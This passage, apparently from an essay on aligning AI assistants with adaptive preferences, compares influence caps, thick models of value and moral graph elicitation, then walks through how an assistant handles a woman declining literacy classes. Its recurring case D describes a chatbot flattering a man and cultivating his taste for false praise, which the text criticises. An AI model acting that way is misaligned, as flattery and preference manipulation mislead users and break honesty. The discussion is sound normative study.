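The first cap limits the total divergence. Kanwal and Tran describe the second as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far apart the two sets of preferences may be at any one time. A cap on speed would have to limit how much the gap grows from one step to the next. A lasting change also adds to the total at every step, so a permanent improvement uses up far more of B than a brief craving of the same size.

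The result depends on the baseline. Suppose the woman in case A values schooling at −1, and a four-month trial would raise this to 0, 1, 2 and then 3, while without the trial it would stay at −1. A similar woman who had always had a school would value schooling at 3 throughout. Let B be 8 and δ be 3.

| What the assistant does | Baseline: life without the programme | Baseline: a woman who always had a school |
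|---|---|---|
| Drops the subject | Total 0, largest gap 0: allowed | Total 16, largest gap 4: forbidden |
| Runs the trial | Total 10, largest gap 4: forbidden | Total 6, largest gap 3: allowed |

Changing the baseline reverses both results, even with the same woman and the same caps. If the baseline is a deprived condition, the cap preserves the deprivation. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's preferences already reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. For education, they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline, but a local tutor who discourages girls would be a deprived baseline too.

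The schooled baseline has a less obvious danger: it can turn a limit on influence into a duty to change the woman. If she refuses the trial and every other offer, her preferences stay at −1, and the assistant breaks both caps by respecting her decision. A designer can avoid this by using the baseline only to decide what the assistant may offer, and never to penalise the assistant for accepting a refusal.

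In case D, the caps have the same weakness as initial reward, since they protect the man only if the baseline predates the flattery.

Four further requirements in *Constructive Alignment* help with what the caps miss:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments. The man's craving for praise conflicts with his wish to succeed, so flattery does badly here.
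- Reflective endorsement requires that she not regret the outcome too much, judged by the preferences she ends up with. Flattery may pass this, because by then the man likes it.
- Epistemic integrity forbids a system from making factual errors behind a preference worse, and permits it to correct them where the evidence is reliable. The chatbot's false praise fails. If the woman believes that adults can't learn to read, the assistant may tell her otherwise.
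- Empowerment under uncertainty tells a system to keep people's options open when it isn't sure what they want, which supports holding the woman's place.

Epistemic integrity covers only facts, so it does not authorize the assistant to correct a moral view, such as a wife's belief that her time belongs to her husband. Correcting a factual error may also change her preferences enough to exceed the caps, so a designer has to decide which requirement takes priority.

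### Asking what a preference is for

All the caps measure how far a preference has moved, but not why the person holds it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of omission causes much of what goes wrong when systems serve preferences. A ranking doesn't show whether a preference comes from addiction, social pressure or a lifelong commitment. Written principles have the opposite weakness, because they can express anything but are often too vague to settle a particular case. "Be helpful", for example, doesn't settle whether helping a student with a take-home exam means giving her the answers.

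They recommend thick models of value, which include some view of what a value is without prescribing which values people should have. Such a model can count only what people consider part of living well, which excludes mere means such as getting rich. It can require that a value come from real practices or moral situations. It can also test whether a value holds up from many points of view, or whether people could justify it to one another. Finally, it can test whether a new value improves on the old one, for instance by correcting a mistake or including something the old one left out.

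The question about improvement can separate cases A and D, which before-and-after approval could not. After a term at school, the woman might say that she used to think a good mother stays at home, and now thinks a good mother can also help with homework. Her new value keeps what she cared about and adds to it. The man in case D would struggle to name anything that his earlier liking for frank answers had left out. The test isn't foolproof, because he might say that he has learned to value people who believe in him, but someone can then ask him whether a chatbot can believe in anyone.

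The best-developed method that Edelman and colleagues describe is moral graph elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and co-workers. A language model interviews people about a hard choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in making it. Some people who began by quoting the Bible ended up caring that she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value over another in that situation, and the graph of these judgements shows which values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

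Such an interview could help a lot in case A. If the woman says that her children should always find someone at home, the assistant can look for lessons that respect this. But participants can see the process as fair even if their values have adapted. In a village where everyone thinks a woman grows wiser by obeying, obedience would be at the top of the graph.

The interviewer may also suggest ideas that people then adopt as their own. Edelman and colleagues point out that in long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish what users want from what a model suggested and they accepted. They raise this as an objection to written principles, but it also applies to interviews by language models. They list how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question, and describe the whole approach as still mostly theoretical.

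A simpler proposal covers case D. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper against aligning AI with aggregated preferences, argues for a minimum standard based on the kind of AI that people would, on reflection, want to encounter. Such an AI would be accurate and honest rather than flattering and validating. This gives the chatbot a clear instruction, but it helps less in case A, where an assistant can be honest and still stop after the first refusal.

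| Target | Instruction in case A | Instruction in case D | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make schooling a real option and keep it open | Protect his ability to judge his own plans | Someone must write the list and set the minimums |
| Role norms | Explain the offer, help her decide, accept the answer | Give an honest opinion kindly | The norms may have adapted too |
| Influence caps | Stay silent or offer a trial, depending on the baseline | Don't cultivate the taste, if the baseline predates it | The baseline may be a deprived condition |
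| Thick models of value | Ask what her refusal protects | Ask what he wants the praise for | The interview may suggest its own answers |

A designer can combine rows. Capabilities are best for deciding what the assistant should make available, role norms for deciding how it should behave, and thick models for finding out why someone refuses. Caps are most useful for limiting repetition and pressure, provided that giving someone accurate information doesn't count toward the cap.

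### Case A from the request to the decision

If the woman asks the assistant to take her name off the list for day classes, it does so at once and confirms it. A preferentist would do the same, and so would London and Heidari, whose second condition protects the life she already values. Acting first also shows her that nothing she says next will affect her request.

The assistant then asks whether she is free to talk, because relatives may share her phone. If she is, it asks whether she would want to go to classes if they were free and safe and someone looked after her children, and tells her she needn't answer. The capability approach supports this question because the question separates what she would choose from what is open to her now. Thick models support asking for her reasons, and Khader's deliberative approach supports asking instead of assuming.

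She says that school isn't for women like her, but that she would like to be able to check the grain merchant's receipts. This is a better answer than yes or no because people are often poor at predicting what they would do in imaginary circumstances, and she has named a use for reading that matters to her now.

The assistant tells her that she could take evening lessons with childcare, try them for a month, learn to read receipts at home over the phone, or do nothing. It says that women her age have finished the course, that about a third of those who start drop out, and that she would lose four hours of work a week. It also says that the neighbours may talk, that it doesn't know how her mother-in-law will react, and that a month of lessons might change what she wants. Epistemic integrity supports correcting any factual mistake about who can learn, and the norms of a good assistant support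 admitting what it doesn't know. Hiding an option in order to steer her would be deception on London and Heidari's account.

It could also ask whether she would say the same about her daughters. Edelman and colleagues would probably see this as helping her reflect, while a strict limit on influence might forbid it. Asking once seems fair, since she can easily ignore the question.

The assistant asks what she would like to do, without recommending anything. The norms of a good assistant support this restraint, as does the reply that capabilities protect a person's options but leave the choice to her. She says no for this season. The assistant accepts that, tells her how to come back, and says the programme will hold an evening place until the end of the month. Empowerment under uncertainty supports holding the place, and a cap on influence supports not raising the subject again unless she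 does or the programme has something new to offer.

The assistant writes in her record that she declined evening lessons this season, rather than that she doesn't want schooling, because it knows only that she declined. If she agrees, it also passes her reasons to the programme without her name, so that officials don't count her refusal as proof that the village needs no classes.
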